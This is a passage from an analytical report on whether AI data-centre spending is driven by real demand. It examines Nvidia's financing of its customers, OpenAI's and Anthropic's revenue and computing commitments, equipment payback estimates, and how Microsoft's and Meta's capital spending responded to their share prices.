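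The history of supplier finance isn't entirely reassuring either. Nvidia's guarantees and neocloud commitments total $150 billion, about 35% of the roughly $424 billion in sales it expects this financial year, based on the final-quarter forecast in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Lucent's credit lines and guarantees in 2000 were less than 25% of its annual sales. The important difference is that Nvidia earned $65 billion of profit in a single quarter and could meet its commitments without going bankrupt.

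Another defence is that Nvidia's investments are small next to its total sales. In the nine months when it bought $58.1 billion of shares, it sold $294 billion of products, so its share purchases equalled 20% of sales, up from about 3% a year earlier. If 60 cents of each dollar invested came back as sales, as in the example, Nvidia funded about 12% of its own sales.

Even a small contribution to Nvidia's sales can matter, because share prices depend heavily on growth. Nvidia's sales grew by about $146 billion compared with the same nine months of 2025, and its purchases of other companies' shares grew by $53 billion. If 60% of that extra money came back as chip orders, it would account for about a fifth of the sales growth, and if all of it came back, just over a third. These figures could be too high, because some of the money went to suppliers and power companies, and because customers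 don't spend it all at once. They could also be too low, because customers borrow on top of what Nvidia gives them. A neocloud that can borrow 80% of the cost of its chips can order $5 of chips for every $1 it gets from Nvidia.

More than half of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the latest quarter, $60.1 billion of $107.6 billion, were to hyperscalers, which don't need Nvidia's money to buy chips. The charge that Nvidia is manufacturing demand is most serious for the other $47.5 billion, which includes sales to neoclouds and grew by 195% in a year. Some of the hyperscalers' purchases are also indirectly circular, because they buy chips to serve OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in both.

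AMD's share payments are smaller. If its share price reached $600 and OpenAI earned every share, the warrant would be worth about $19 billion a year over five years, or less than 3% of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Adding Meta's warrant would double that amount.

The strongest of the defenders' three replies is that customers are using the chips. Oracle's chips are nearly all in use and CoreWeave's rental prices are rising, so it is hard to argue that Nvidia is paying customers to buy chips they don't want.

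A chip in constant use is evidence only that somebody wants the computing at the price they are paying. When OpenAI charges its users less than the computing costs, its investors cover the difference, and Nvidia is now one of those investors. This demand could shrink quickly if the investors stopped paying, even if every chip had been running at full capacity until then.

In that case Nvidia would sell fewer chips to its customers, and its shares in them would fall. Its stakes were worth $99 billion in July, according to Francis, so if they lost half their value it would lose about $50 billion, which is less than one quarter's profit at the current rate. The customers are in a much weaker position. Kress said in November that Nvidia would keep helping to finance selected customers' data centres but would look very carefully at each one. If it became much choosier, OpenAI and the neoclouds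 would have to find the money elsewhere, and their orders for next year would show how much of this demand had depended on Nvidia.

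## OpenAI and Anthropic as customers: where their money comes from

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend a combined total of about $1.65 trillion on computing. Cloud companies cite orders like these to defend their building plans. If people and businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic enough to cover the bill, the orders are good evidence that demand drives the spending. If investors and suppliers have to cover it, the orders depend on financial markets, and share prices affect the building through the two companies' finances.

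### Revenue

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it had to publish its accounts. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from what it tells investors and what they pass on to reporters.

| Revenue, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | about 3.5 | about 1.5 | about 5 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 6.7 | 11.5 | about 18 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 10 | 17 | 27 |

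OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times what it was a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's was more than 11 times what it was a year earlier, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. Their combined revenue grew about fivefold over the year. Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown mostly to models that customers disliked and to a strong new model from OpenAI.

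Both companies prefer to quote run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a year. Anthropic annualises 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions. Its run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It had risen by $10 billion in a month, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). That figure is roughly consistent with its accounts, since $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year and sales were still rising.

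Reported figures for OpenAI's run-rate have been much less reliable. The run-rate passed $40 billion in August, up from about $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). In late September, people familiar with the accounts told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that it was nearing $70 billion. Ten days later, OpenAI gave investors a figure $20 billion lower, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026).

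At the end of November the figure was still about $50 billion, roughly 20% below OpenAI's own target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, links the stall to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. Businesses can switch models fairly easily, so trouble at one developer doesn't necessarily mean weaker demand for AI, but it is serious for a cloud company that has bet on that developer, as Oracle has on OpenAI.

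### Losses

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but its operating loss was only $1.26 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue. About $94 billion of the net loss was a change in the value of financial instruments, according to the research firm Sacra. Mowshowitz attributes the first-half part of this change to notes that investors could turn into shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

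That loss includes a $5 billion charge in the third quarter, which is evidence about demand. Anthropic normally books computing 12 to 18 months ahead, but it needed more than it had expected, so it bought some at short notice and paid a premium. Without that charge and a $2 billion one for matching its employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $6.5 billion in the quarter instead of losing $536 million.

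OpenAI loses far more. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), so the full operating loss was $13.5 billion. On the adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 a quarter earlier.

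### What the two companies have promised

Anthropic's November filing lists $900.9 billion in commitments to suppliers and landlords, nearly all for computing. OpenAI has promised about $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). The yearly averages below spread each company's total evenly over the 51 months from October 2026 to December 2030, although the actual payments will probably start smaller and grow.

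| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run-rate revenue | $50 billion | $81 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $13.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cash and similar assets, autumn 2026 | over $130 billion | $131 billion, before it raised another $81 billion in November |
| Computing promised by the end of 2030 | about $750 billion | $451.6 billion |
| Average computing bill per year | about $175 billion | about $105 billion |

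Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 30% to cover its average computing bill, and OpenAI's would have to grow to three and a half times its present size. Both companies also have to pay staff and other expenses. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that pace its reserves would last about three years, but its computing bill is about to rise steeply.

Anthropic can comfortably meet its near-term payments. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, which is less than its run-rate revenue, and the cash from its share sale would cover that amount by itself. Its ability to make later payments is harder to assess, because almost all of the $449 billion due after 2030 falls between 2031 and 2045, and nobody can reliably forecast AI revenue that far ahead.

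Anthropic's contracts generally let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At the end of June, customers had committed $10.8 billion to Anthropic, recorded as its backlog, while Anthropic had committed more than 80 times as much to its suppliers. It has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

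A cloud company can truthfully count a contract with Anthropic as signed backlog, and Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the computing. But Anthropic signed the contract because it expects customers who haven't signed anything yet. The backlog is therefore mostly evidence of expected demand.

### How much of the cloud backlog depends on them

Oracle is the clearest case of a supplier relying on these two customers. It signed a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, and Anthropic has since agreed to buy more than $100 billion of computing from it. If Oracle counts both contracts in full, they make up about 60% of its backlog.

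Anthropic has also promised more than $100 billion each to Amazon and SpaceX. Leases with Google and the chip designer Broadcom account for nearly a third of its commitments, or about $300 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes an earlier contract for Anthropic to pay xAI, a direct competitor that is now part of SpaceX, $1.25 billion a month. That is $15 billion a year, or about a sixth of SpaceX's planned capital spending for 2026.

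OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised to spend more than the combined backlog of Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which is about $1.47 trillion. The comparison is rough because some of the promises are leases on chips and buildings, which never enter a cloud company's backlog, and a large part of the rest are commitments to Amazon and Google. If either developer failed, several of the biggest builders would lose orders at the same time.

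### Is the revenue recycled?

Dario Perkins, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard, argued in May 2026 that the surge in AI revenue did not settle whether the spending could last (*Dario Perkins on the AI capex debate*). Perkins called most of the surge "revenue recycling". Hyperscalers spend about $700 billion a year on data centres, which is revenue for chip makers and builders. Some of the money returns to the hyperscalers as orders from companies such as OpenAI, in which they own stakes, and they also record gains when those stakes rise in value. AI developers and the hyperscalers themselves account for much of the growth in demand for computing. Perkins wrote that a much larger share of the money has to come from ordinary businesses and consumers for the spending to last.

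The capital gains are easy to separate out because a company records them as other income, so they raise its profit but not its cloud sales. They can be huge. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic and valued the stake at $60.6 billion by February 2026.

Anthropic's customer base is too large to consist mainly of AI companies passing money around. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. No customer accounted for more than 10% of its sales in the first nine months, and the five largest made up about a quarter. Even if all five were cloud companies or start-ups spending investors' money, the others would still have paid about $13 billion of Anthropic's $17 billion in third-quarter revenue. Some of the others will also be start-ups funded by venture capital, and nobody has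 measured how many. But more than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 over the year, and about 40 million smaller ones accounted for a quarter of the revenue.

OpenAI publishes less about its revenue sources. More than half of its revenue now comes from businesses, and advertising in ChatGPT has reached a run rate of $3 billion. Most of the rest presumably comes from subscribers.

So most of the revenue seems to come from outside the industry. The next thing to check is how far it pays for what the two companies spend. On the adjusted figures, which leave out pay in shares, OpenAI's revenue covered 40% of its operating costs in the second quarter and 48% in the third. Anthropic's covered more than all of its costs in both. Adding the two together gives

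(6.7 + 11.5) / (16.8 + 9.3) ≈ 70% in the second quarter

(10 + 17) / (20.9 + 14.5) ≈ 76% in the third

By the autumn, customers were therefore paying about three quarters of the two companies' costs, and investors were paying the rest. On these figures, Perkins's description fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic, and it fitted both better in May than in November. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors since its founding and still had $131 billion, so investors' money had paid for only about $10 billion of its past spending.

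Perkins's argument is stronger on what the computing is for. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers and $9.7 billion, four fifths of the total, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Customers supplied the money for this second part but didn't use the computing. If Anthropic decided that a new model wasn't worth training, its need for computing could fall sharply even while its customers carried on as before. It would probably lose them soon afterwards, as OpenAI's flat autumn suggests, so neither company can safely stop while the other continues. This part of the demand seems to come more from competition between the two companies than from customers waiting for capacity.

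### Money from suppliers

Grogan writes that an ordinary investor presses a start-up to keep its computing bill down, but a cloud company that owns part of the start-up and also sells it the computing gains from a bigger bill. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI by early 2026. Amazon's latest quarterly report discloses a credit facility that Anthropic can draw on as Amazon delivers computing to it, and an option for Amazon to invest $5 billion more in Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

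Grogan expected this arrangement to collapse as free models caught up with paid ones, and wrote in March that the era of companies like Anthropic was over. By the autumn, Anthropic's quarterly revenue had more than tripled. Still, the incentive Grogan describes is real and helps explain how the commitments grew so large.

Suppliers' investments are small beside those commitments. Microsoft's $13 billion, Amazon's $8 billion, Nvidia's $30 billion in OpenAI and AMD's planned $5 billion in Anthropic add up to $56 billion, about 3% of what the two developers have promised to spend. Google has also invested in Anthropic, but including its money wouldn't change the comparison much. Investors who aren't suppliers matter more. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), so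 it gave up only about 5% of the company to pay for more than a year of computing.

OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. It has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after cutting both the amount and the valuation it sought, and has put off going public until 2027. On the day Forlini reported the stall in OpenAI's revenue, CoreWeave's shares fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, though its chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee the day before had also worried investors. OpenAI's commitments average $175 billion a year, so it can keep them only if its revenue grows very fast or investors keep providing large sums. Share prices could therefore affect how much Oracle builds by affecting OpenAI, its largest customer, even though Oracle's own share price seems to have had little effect.

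### Rental prices and tokens

The price of renting an AI chip has risen recently, even for the older chips that CoreWeave and Oracle rent out. Prices had fallen for a while before that, and Amazon cut what it charges for some Nvidia chips by up to 45% in June 2025. Rent on a chip normally drops as it ages, because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. When rents rise on chips that are several years old, buyers must be short of chips of any age. If OpenAI and Anthropic were ordering computing that nobody needed, rents should be falling, especially as companies install more chips.

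This is the best evidence of demand from outside the developers' own accounts, but it isn't fully independent of them. OpenAI buys from CoreWeave and Oracle, and Anthropic buys from Oracle. They use much of what they buy to train models, and pay for it partly with investors' money.

Companies also report how many tokens their models process. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and developers usually charge businesses by the token. Google's monthly total rose from 480 trillion in the spring of 2025 to 1.3 quadrillion that October. But the total includes answers that Google gives away, such as the AI summaries above search results, and newer models use many tokens reasoning before they answer. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of what people will pay, though they are a good measure of how heavily the chips are used.

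Surveys that ask companies whether they use AI have a similar weakness, because a firm with one subscription counts the same as one that spends millions. Anthropic's customer figures are more useful. At the end of September, about 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over the past year, and more than 1,900 had spent at least $1 million. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now pay about nine times as much in total. Businesses don't usually increase spending that much on something they are only trying out, though finance departments will start to question bills that grow this fast.

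### How much revenue would pay for the equipment?

Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that any payback calculation depends on how long the equipment lasts, how heavily it is used and what customers will pay. A simple version leaves out the last two and gives the revenue the equipment must bring in each year.

The four hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If 75% of it is for AI, as CreditSights estimated, that is about $550 billion. The revenue from this equipment has to replace it as it wears out, pay for electricity, staff and repairs, and give investors a return. Suppose running costs are 10% of the purchase price each year, as in the CoreWeave example above, and investors want 10% on their money. On average only half of the money is still tied up over the equipment's life, so the return costs about 5% of the purchase price. Then

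revenue needed per year = purchase price × (1 / life + 0.10 + 0.05)

With the six-year life that Alphabet uses for most of its servers, each dollar of equipment has to bring in about 32 cents a year. With a three-year life, it has to bring in 48 cents, about 50% more, since the running costs and the return don't change.

| Equipment the four firms bought for AI | Purchase price | Revenue needed per year, six-year life | Revenue needed per year, three-year life |
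|---|---|---|---|
| In 2026 | $550 billion | $174 billion | $266 billion |
| In 2024 to 2026 | $1,050 billion | $333 billion | $508 billion |

These estimates are probably somewhat high because they assume that buildings wear out as fast as servers and that AI already accounted for 75% of capex in 2024.

It is less obvious what should count as AI revenue. Published ratios of spending to revenue differ enormously, mostly because people count different things. The table below compares the four firms' total capex for 2026 with four possible measures of AI revenue. The cloud sales come from Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), and all quarterly figures are multiplied by four to give annual rates.

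| What counts as AI revenue | Yearly amount | Capex per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's third-quarter sales | $108 billion | $6.80 |
| Their latest run-rates | $131 billion | $5.60 |
| Run-rates plus all Amazon and Google cloud sales | $438 billion | $1.70 |
| The same plus Nvidia's data-centre sales | $868 billion | $0.80 |

The last two answers are far too high. Cloud sales include ordinary storage and databases unrelated to AI. They also include what Anthropic pays Amazon and Google, so a dollar that a business pays Anthropic can appear twice. Nvidia's sales are a worse measure because they are mostly the capex itself, so counting them treats the cost of the data centres as income from them.

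The fairest way to measure AI revenue is to count money from outside the industry only once. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue run-rates total $131 billion. The count should also include what other customers pay cloud companies for AI, but the companies don't publish that figure. Amazon's and Google's combined quarterly cloud sales grew by about $29 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, or $114 billion at a yearly rate. If AI caused all of that growth and none of it came from OpenAI or Anthropic, outside revenue would be about $245 billion. The real figure for these four companies is probably well below that, though AI sales at Microsoft and elsewhere would add to it.

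Revenue of $131 billion to $245 billion might cover the equipment bought in 2026 alone, if it lasts six years. It doesn't cover everything bought since 2024, even then. If the equipment lasts three years, the gap is a factor of two to four. This comparison overstates the gap a little, because much of the equipment bought in 2026 hasn't started earning yet. It also understates the gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic can't spend all of their revenue on computing, and some of their computing spending goes to Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX.

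The amount needed also keeps growing. If the assets last six years, three quarters of the $1.04 trillion that analysts expect the four firms to spend in 2027 would require another $247 billion of revenue a year, bringing the total to about $580 billion. Outside revenue would have to grow to between 2.4 and 4.4 times its present size. This is conceivable, since the two developers' sales grew fivefold in the past year, but one developer's sales haven't grown for two months and the other's growth has slowed.

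Whether six years is realistic depends on whether the shortage lasts. According to Thoelcke, CoreWeave's chief executive told the television host Jim Cramer that from next year Nvidia chips bought four years ago would earn more than in any year so far. As long as that holds, six years looks cautious. If supply catches up, customers will drop the oldest chips first, because those use the most electricity for the same work. A chip with years left in the accounts could then stop earning money within months.

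## Microsoft: spending while capacity runs short

Microsoft pays for its data centres out of its own income and still has cash left over. In the year to June 2026 it returned more than $43 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks (Microsoft, 2026). A company that is buying back its own shares doesn't need a high share price to fund construction. If the stock market affects what Microsoft builds, it is probably because managers want to please investors. Investors have punished the company for its spending several times since the start of 2025, so there is a record of how managers responded.

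### The DeepSeek shock and the dropped leases

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, very little by American standards. Investors worried that AI would need far fewer chips than they had assumed. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, and Microsoft's fell about 2%.

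Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that people would use more AI as it became cheaper. Earlier that month Microsoft had said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025, and it kept the plan when it reported results two days after the shock. Its shares then fell 6% because its cloud business, Azure, had grown more slowly than investors hoped. Microsoft's total capex for the year, including finance leases, came to $88 billion.

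In late February analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled data centre leases totalling a couple of hundred megawatts. A month later they said it had abandoned about two gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over six months. By that account, Microsoft began pulling back in autumn 2024, well before DeepSeek's model came out. TD Cowen thought Microsoft had lined up more space than its own forecasts required, partly because it had decided not to supply some of the computing that OpenAI wanted for training.

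Microsoft seems to have dropped the leases because it expected less demand, not because its shares had fallen. According to TD Cowen, it let Google and Meta take over some of the space. The episode counts against the idea that AI spending is a race no firm dares leave.

### The end of the shortage keeps moving

Microsoft's capacity shortage has lasted longer than the company forecast. In January 2025 its finance chief, Amy Hood, expected supply to roughly match near-term demand by June. In July she said the shortage would last until at least December. In October Microsoft moved the earliest end date to June 2026, CIO Dive reported, and Hood said, "We know we're behind," according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2025). In April 2026 Microsoft said it would stay short of capacity through at least the end of the year.

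Microsoft was expanding during that time, and planned to raise its AI capacity by 80% in the year to June 2026. A company that wants to justify its spending has a reason to exaggerate a shortage, but it gains little from telling investors when the shortage will end and then missing the date three times. The missed dates suggest that demand surprised Microsoft's managers.

Shortly after the October 2025 results, Nadella said on the podcast BG2 that Microsoft's main problem was now a shortage of buildings with power and cooling ready, rather than a shortage of chips. Chips could therefore sit in storage, which means a cloud company can have too many chips and too little computing to sell at the same time. The leases Microsoft had dropped might have helped eventually, though few of those buildings would have been ready so soon. By July 2026 Microsoft had cut the time between a chip's arrival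 and its first use by nearly half in its largest regions.

### Spending more after investors objected

The table shows how Microsoft's shares reacted to five sets of results, in late trading or the next day, and what the company did next. The source for the October 2025 share reaction is SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s stock falls on AI spending concerns* (2025), for July 2026 it is SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026), and for October 2026 it is Wheatley's *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (2026).

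| Results | Capex in the quarter | Azure growth over a year | Share reaction | What Microsoft did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $22.6 billion | 31% | −6% | Kept its plan for the year |
| October 2025 | $34.9 billion | 40% | almost −4% | Spent more the next quarter |
| January 2026 | $37.5 billion | 39% | −10% | Announced a plan of about $190 billion for 2026 in April |
| July 2026 | $41 billion | 43% | +9% | Spent more the next quarter |
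| October 2026 | $45.2 billion | 48% | about +4% | Forecast more than $50 billion for the next quarter |

Microsoft's share price fell in January 2026, taking about $357 billion off its market value, although its profit had beaten expectations. Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley told Microsoft's managers that investors were worried because capex was growing faster than expected and Azure perhaps a little slower. Microsoft replied that Azure's growth depended on how the company divided up its scarce chips. Hood said that Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters.

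Microsoft gave many of those chips to its own researchers and to products such as Copilot, its AI assistant. Managers who mainly wanted to lift the share price could have given the chips to Azure, because a higher Azure figure would have pleased investors sooner. But investors were also impatient for Copilot to sell, so the choice did not go against their wishes.

Investors were also worried about OpenAI, which accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog, or roughly $280 billion. The backlog had been $392 billion three months earlier, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, and OpenAI had since committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Hood pointed to the other 55%, which came from a wide range of customers and had grown by 28% in a year.

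Microsoft had been choosier than Oracle. Nadella told analysts in October 2025 that Microsoft turned some business away and that each time "the day after, I feel better". But after signing its own contract with OpenAI, Microsoft also depended heavily on one customer.

In April 2026, three months after the 10% fall in its share price, Microsoft said it would spend about $190 billion in 2026. About $25 billion of that came from higher component prices. The remaining $165 billion was still more than the minimum of $140 billion that Fitzgerald had estimated in January. Managers catering to investors would have cut spending or at least held it steady.

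### The smaller forecasts of July and October

Microsoft has lowered its 2026 spending forecast twice since April, and its shares rose both times. The first reduction, to $175 billion, only reflected a change in how Microsoft accounts for leases, so it is not clear evidence of catering to investors, though it made the headline number look better to people worried about capex.

The second reduction, to $170 billion, came from late deliveries by outside providers of computing capacity. These delays can lower Microsoft's capex because Microsoft records the full value of a finance lease when the lease begins. According to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), Hood expected that capacity in the second half of the financial year, in early 2027. Microsoft has therefore only postponed this spending.

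Nobody can tell how much of the October rise in Microsoft's shares came from the lower spending, because investors got two pieces of good news at once. Azure's revenue of $33.17 billion, which Microsoft disclosed in dollars for the first time, beat analysts' forecast by almost $1 billion, and Microsoft's cash spending on property and equipment was 14% below what analysts had expected. Alphabet's shares plunged that week despite its cloud growth, so cloud growth alone wasn't enough to please investors. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Hood also said Microsoft would keep its free cash flow positive in the year to June 2027.

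### Why the shares fell again, and the talk of a glut

By 2 December 2026 Microsoft's shares were 15% below their record, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Microsoft Sells Off Before AI CapEx Actually Peaks* (2026), a summary of a CNBC programme. The article attributes the fall to worries about capex and a glut of chips at Azure, and to yields on ten-year government bonds, which were back above 5%. Higher yields make profits that are years away worth less today. Yields can't explain the whole fall, since they had briefly passed 5.30% in mid-October, before Microsoft's shares lost 7% in the month to 24 November.

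The other reported causes vary by day. On 13 November the shares fell because Anthropic's new workplace tools compete with Microsoft's own software, according to *Microsoft Stocks Fall 2.5% Toward $520 as Anthropic Pressures Azure* (Morgan, 2026). On 25 November investors were selling AI shares generally and worrying about tariffs and inflation, according to *Microsoft Stock Slides Over 3%* (International Business Times, 2026). On 4 December the shares lost another 3% after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled.

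Only some of this is bad news for data centres. Anthropic's success may hurt sales of Microsoft Office, but Anthropic also rents computing from Microsoft and has promised to pay at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Microsoft's share price can therefore fall because another company's AI is selling well. The OpenAI report matters more to Azure because OpenAI makes up so much of the backlog.

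Microsoft's results so far show little sign of a chip surplus. Azure's growth sped up in each of the last three quarters as capex rose, when it should have slowed if chips were piling up unused. Microsoft expects Azure to grow by up to 50% in the current quarter, and rents for older chips have been rising too. The CNBC panel worried that investors would sell Microsoft now if they decided that AI spending would peak in late 2027, but that is a prediction about a future surplus.

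24/7 Wall St. also reported that mentions of chip shortages on companies' earnings calls had jumped by 83%. The companies it named, Apple and the carmaker Stellantis, are paying more for chips. This is evidence that chips are scarce, but not that Microsoft has customers for all the chips it owns.

Microsoft's backlog gives some support to people who worry about a glut. It was $677 billion at the end of September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, about $1 billion less than in June, so new contracts roughly replaced the work that Microsoft delivered. New commercial orders were 12% lower than a year earlier, although that earlier quarter had included an unusually large Azure order. One flat quarter doesn't mean much, but if the backlog starts to shrink while capex keeps growing, that worry will deserve more attention.

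### What a reported shortage proves

Microsoft's claim that demand exceeds supply is self-reported, and outsiders can't count the customers it turns away. The best evidence for the claim comes from 2026, when engineers got more work out of the existing machines and Microsoft sold the extra capacity within the same quarter, which helped Azure beat its forecasts. So customers were waiting to buy more at the prices Microsoft was charging.

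Some of the demand for Microsoft's scarce capacity comes from inside the company. Hood said in January that new chips go first to Copilot and the company's other products, then to research, and Azure's customers get what remains. Neither Copilot nor the research teams pay a market price for the chips. Outside customers may also ask several cloud companies for the same capacity when they expect to wait, and each company would count the request as unmet demand.

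A queue is also weaker evidence of demand if the price doesn't cover the cost. GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, is a small test of this. Until June 2026 subscribers paid a mostly flat fee, so heavy users could cost Microsoft more than they paid. Microsoft then began charging by use. Copilot revenue rose by more than 60% from the previous quarter, the number of business subscribers kept growing and profit margins improved. Many customers were evidently willing to pay closer to the full cost, though the new prices applied for only one month of that quarter.

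The payback calculation from the previous section gives a rough answer for Azure as a whole. Microsoft's capex in the year to June 2026 was about $145 billion. If equipment lasts six years, each dollar has to bring in about 32 cents a year:

145 × 0.32 ≈ $46 billion a year

Azure's revenue in the following quarter was $10.8 billion higher than a year before, or $43 billion at a yearly rate. This increase nearly covers the cost of a year's building, or about 60% of it if the equipment lasts only three years. The true share may be higher, because the comparison leaves out what Microsoft earns from Copilot and some of the capex replaced old machines. But some of Azure's extra sales run on rented capacity that isn't in capex, which may make the true share lower.

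Part of the money also comes from AI developers that spend investors' cash. Microsoft said that nearly 90% of its $214 billion of cloud revenue that year came from customers other than the leading AI developers, so those developers paid it more than $21 billion. If they spent almost all of that on Azure, they made up about a fifth of Azure's sales. OpenAI made up 45% of the backlog in January, so Microsoft's future sales depend on OpenAI much more than its current sales do.

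As in the telecoms boom, the current shortage may not last. Weiss asked in April "who's paying for all this", because surveys of companies' technology chiefs showed no increase in overall budgets. Nadella answered that customers would pay with the money AI saved them or the revenue it brought in, but a shortage today doesn't show that this prediction is right.

Microsoft has some protection if demand weakens. Hood said in January that customers had already contracted for most of the AI chips Microsoft was buying, for most of the chips' useful life. The contracts don't protect Microsoft if a customer such as OpenAI can't pay. The average contract in the backlog lasts only 2.3 years because the backlog also includes shorter software deals.

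In July 2026, Hood also offered the reassurance that Microsoft could slow its spending. About three quarters of its capex in the latest quarter went on chips and other short-lived equipment, which it can order at fairly short notice. Nadella added that everyone in the industry was reading about 1873, when a railway boom ended in a financial panic, and that the cycle would have "ups and downs". If Microsoft starts to lose customers, its chip orders should fall first, while it finishes buildings that it now expects to use for 25 years.

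## Meta and Apple: heavy and light spending on the same stock market

Meta rents out little computing, so it can't answer sceptical shareholders as Microsoft could, by pointing to customers waiting for its cloud service. Advertising brought in $196 billion of Meta's $201 billion revenue in 2025 (Meta, 2026). The company uses its data centres mainly to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, to place ads and to train its own AI models. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns about 13% of the company but controls about 61% of the votes (Gioino, 2026), so shareholders who dislike his plans can sell their shares but can't remove him. Apple is richer than Meta and builds far less, which makes the two companies useful to compare.

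### Meta's forecasts and its share price

The table gives Meta's capex forecast on each results day since January 2025 and how its shares had moved by the next trading day.

| Results | Capex forecast | Share move |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $60–65 billion for 2025 | +2% |
| April 2025 | $64–72 billion | +4% |
| July 2025 | $66–72 billion | +11% |
| October 2025 | $70–72 billion, with "notably larger" growth in 2026 | −11% |
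| January 2026 | $115–135 billion for 2026 | +10% |
| April 2026 | $125–145 billion | – |
| July 2026 | $130–145 billion | – |
| October 2026 | $135–145 billion | −7% |

Meta did not lower a forecast on any of these days, regardless of how investors had reacted the time before. Its 2025 spending was slightly above the top of its last forecast range.

The fall in Meta's shares in October 2025 is the best test of whether its share price drives its spending. Meta had raised the bottom of its 2025 spending range by $4 billion and warned that spending would grow by more dollars in 2026 than in 2025. Analysts were less worried than shareholders, according to Newsday (2025), and were forecasting $97 billion for 2026. Three months later Meta announced a 2026 range that started $18 billion above that forecast, and its shares rose 10%. Shareholders probably reacted differently because Meta also forecast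 that sales in the next quarter would be 26% to 34% higher than a year earlier.

Investors had therefore punished a vague plan and then rewarded a bigger one. A manager who wanted only to please them couldn't have learned from their reactions on those two days whether to build more or less.

Meta also stopped its share buybacks, which shareholders like. It bought back $26.2 billion of shares in the first nine months of 2025 and none in the next nine. During that second period, its long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion to $83.7 billion, as Meta (2026) reported in July. Managers who cared mainly about the share price would more likely have cut back on building and kept buying shares.

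Meta (2026) attributed the April 2026 increase mainly to higher component prices, so the increase reflects less ambition than the headline suggests. The October 2026 fall in Meta's shares was also not clearly a reaction to capex. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that the shares first rose more than 5% that evening. By six o'clock they were up only 2.9%, according to Veiga (2026) in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. Investors also had to consider a new class of shares and a New Mexico judge's order that Meta pay $25 billion over an old privacy scandal, which Meta plans to appeal.

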